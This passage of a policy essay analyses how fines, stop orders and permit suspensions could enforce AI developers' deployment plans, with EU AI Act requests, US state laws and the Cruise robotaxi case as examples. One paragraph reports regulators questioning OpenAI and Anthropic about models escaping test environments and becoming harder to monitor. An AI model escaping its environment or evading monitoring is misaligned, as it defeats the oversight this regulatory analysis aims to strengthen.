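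It is less certain how soon a company would be fined for not answering. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would send a second request before imposing a fine. Article 101 does not require a second request, so the Commission most likely intends to send it as a reminder.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models in use. An auditor of a deployment plan would ask many of the same questions.

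On Friday, November 6, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

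By then, about 11 weeks had passed. The companies had answered the August requests, but the AI Office was still analysing the replies. The example release takes ten weeks to go from its first outside customer to the general public, so at this pace it would be complete before the AI Office had finished analysing the developer's first answers. The Commission may well get faster with practice, but a plan with short stages can't depend on the Commission's ordinary procedure.

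The AI Office also has few specialists. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, such as their evaluation results.

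An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could in principle act against a company that publishes a deployment plan and then ignores it. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Virkkunen told journalists in November that several unnamed American states were also investigating.

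### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will keep to its plan if the expected penalty is greater than what it would gain from breaking the plan. If *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *G* is the gain, the condition is:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. The figure is unconfirmed, and it serves here only to show the scale of a large developer. A company earning $65 billion a year takes in about $124,000 a minute:

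| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU, if last year's turnover was also $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| EU, if last year's turnover was $13 billion | $390 million | 2 days |

The last row matters because the AI Act bases the maximum fine on revenue from the preceding financial year. If a company's revenue has grown fivefold since then, the maximum fine is one-fifth as large a share of its current revenue as it would be if revenue had stayed the same.

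Suppose that a fifth of the company's revenue depends on a new model, and that by skipping a stage condition it can release the model 30 days early. Its gain in revenue is:

0.2 × $65 billion × 30/365 ≈ $1.07 billion

If the company thinks it has a 25% chance of being punished, the fine has to exceed:

$1.07 billion ÷ 0.25 ≈ $4.3 billion

This is more than twice the highest fine in the table. At $1.95 billion, the chance of a penalty would have to be at least 55%. In California, even a company certain to be caught would gain more than it paid in penalties unless a court counted more than 1,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each.

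Only part of the extra revenue is profit, however, because the company has to pay for the computing that its new customers use. If it keeps 30% of the extra revenue, its gain is about $320 million and the necessary fine drops to about $1.3 billion, which the EU could impose if last year's turnover was $65 billion. The gain could be smaller, because some customers would have waited the 30 days and bought the model anyway, or larger, if the early release wins customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with a rival.

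Nobody knows the right value for *p*. To fine a company, an authority has to discover the breach, prove it, and decide that a fine is worth the trouble. If it has a 50% chance of discovering a breach and a 50% chance of then imposing a fine, *p* is 25%. Political pressure can lower *p*. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Before August, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

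These calculations leave out reasons to comply other than fines. Managers may fear lawsuits or bad publicity, and many want their models to be safe. But a regulator needs penalties mainly for companies where the wish to launch outweighs these reasons.

### How a stop order changes the sum

A stop order takes away the same thing that the company gained by breaking the plan, which is time on the market. Suppose the company again releases its model 30 days early and has a 25% chance of being caught. This time the authority takes the model off the market for *D* days. Each day costs the company about as much as each early day earned it, so the daily amount cancels out:

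0.25 × *D* > 30, so *D* > 120 days

The suspension would also need to last 120 days for a company with a tenth of the revenue or twice the profit margin. A legislature has to keep raising fines as companies grow, but it doesn't have to adjust the length of the suspension. If the order stopped all the company's sales instead of the fifth that depends on the new model, 24 days would be enough.

In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks that having to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a one-time fine.

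An order also limits the harm because it can come sooner than a fine. An order on day 17 would end customers' use of the example developer's web function after one day, whereas they would have used it for months by the time the Commission fined the developer for opening it.

Short suspensions deter less than they might seem to. The US government's controls on Claude Fable 5, which were not a penalty for a broken plan, lasted 18 days. A suspension of that length would not cancel out a 30-day head start, even if it were certain, unless it covered more of the company's sales. An authority that worries about the effect on customers may hardly ever order a long suspension. If the chance of suspension falls to 5%, the suspension has to last more than 600 days to deter the same breach.

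### Cruise's driverless permits

California has already used this kind of power against a technology company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. The department considered the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the point where the car stopped. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise had to satisfy the department to get the permits back.

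Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. State and federal fines over how Cruise had reported the crash totaled about $2.1 million. The suspension hurt the company far more than the fines did, though it does not explain everything that followed, because Cruise had other problems.

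The DMV could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The department issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public service, so it could suspend the last two and let Cruise keep testing with a driver. A regulator that issued a permit for each stage of a deployment plan could do the same with the example release. It could close stage 2 after the developer opened web access and let the 40 vetted organisations keep using the model.

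The American laws on frontier AI create no such permits. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois will require describe the company, not the safety of its models. The precedent is also not entirely encouraging, because the DMV suspended the permits after somebody had been badly hurt, and it relied on the company for much of its evidence.

### Where enforcement fails

An order to withdraw a model does not affect copies that others have already downloaded. Once a developer has published the weights, a suspension therefore does it little harm, and deterrence depends on fines alone. In the EU, stopping publication would probably require an interim measure, and the Commission would need evidence of an infringement while the model was still on the developer's servers.

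The EU can more easily enforce its rules against foreign developers that want European customers. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. A company with large European sales has revenue to lose and bank accounts from which to pay, but a foreign developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe has neither. The Commission could still fine it €15 million but might never collect the money.

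An authority may be reluctant to withdraw a model that customers depend on. If hospitals use the example agent to protect their networks, an order that switches it off overnight could leave them open to attack. The more customers a developer signs up before anyone notices a breach of the plan, the harder it becomes to withdraw the model, which gives the developer an incentive to expand quickly.

A good plan makes this less likely because it lets the authority order something narrower. In the example, the AI Office could have the developer turn off web access and leave the rest of the agent running. If the whole agent had to be withdrawn, the developer could give customers the older model that its rollback plan provides for. An authority could also let hospitals keep using the agent for a few extra weeks under closer monitoring, while cutting off new customers immediately.

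### The incentive to write vague plans

Enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. The three states punish a company for breaking its own framework but let it decide much of what the framework says. A developer that promises a filter with a 98% catch rate can therefore be caught if the filter falls short, while a developer with a worse filter that promises only "appropriate safeguards" probably can't be.

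A developer gains little by putting a number in its deployment plan, and it could be fined for missing that number, a risk that a vague phrase would avoid. Its lawyers will notice this quickly. Larger fines make the problem worse because they increase the risk of being specific without penalizing vagueness. After a few cases, deployment plans might contain no commitments specific enough to break.

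The most direct remedy is a law specifying which entries need a number or a name. A regulator could require each plan to include a maximum number of users for each stage, a rollback time, a catch rate and the test used to measure it, and the name of the person who approves. It would then treat a plan without these entries as a missing document, which all three states already punish. The developer would still choose the figures and could set lenient ones, but customers and reviewers would see how lenient they were.

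Strict default rules would help with whatever the list leaves out. If a plan did not mention web access, the rule could be that the agent has none. If it gave no condition for moving to stage 2, the release would stay in stage 1. Omissions would then restrict the developer, which would have to ask in writing for any further permission.

The law should also punish honest mistakes less than evasions. A developer that finds its filter catching 94% instead of 98%, reports this within days and holds the release while it fixes the filter could be fined little or nothing, while one that hides the result could face the full fine and a suspension. The law should make it easy to amend a plan in advance, as the example developer could have done before day 16. Companies will be more willing to make exact promises if they can change them openly, and an authority can then treat an unannounced change as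 deliberate.
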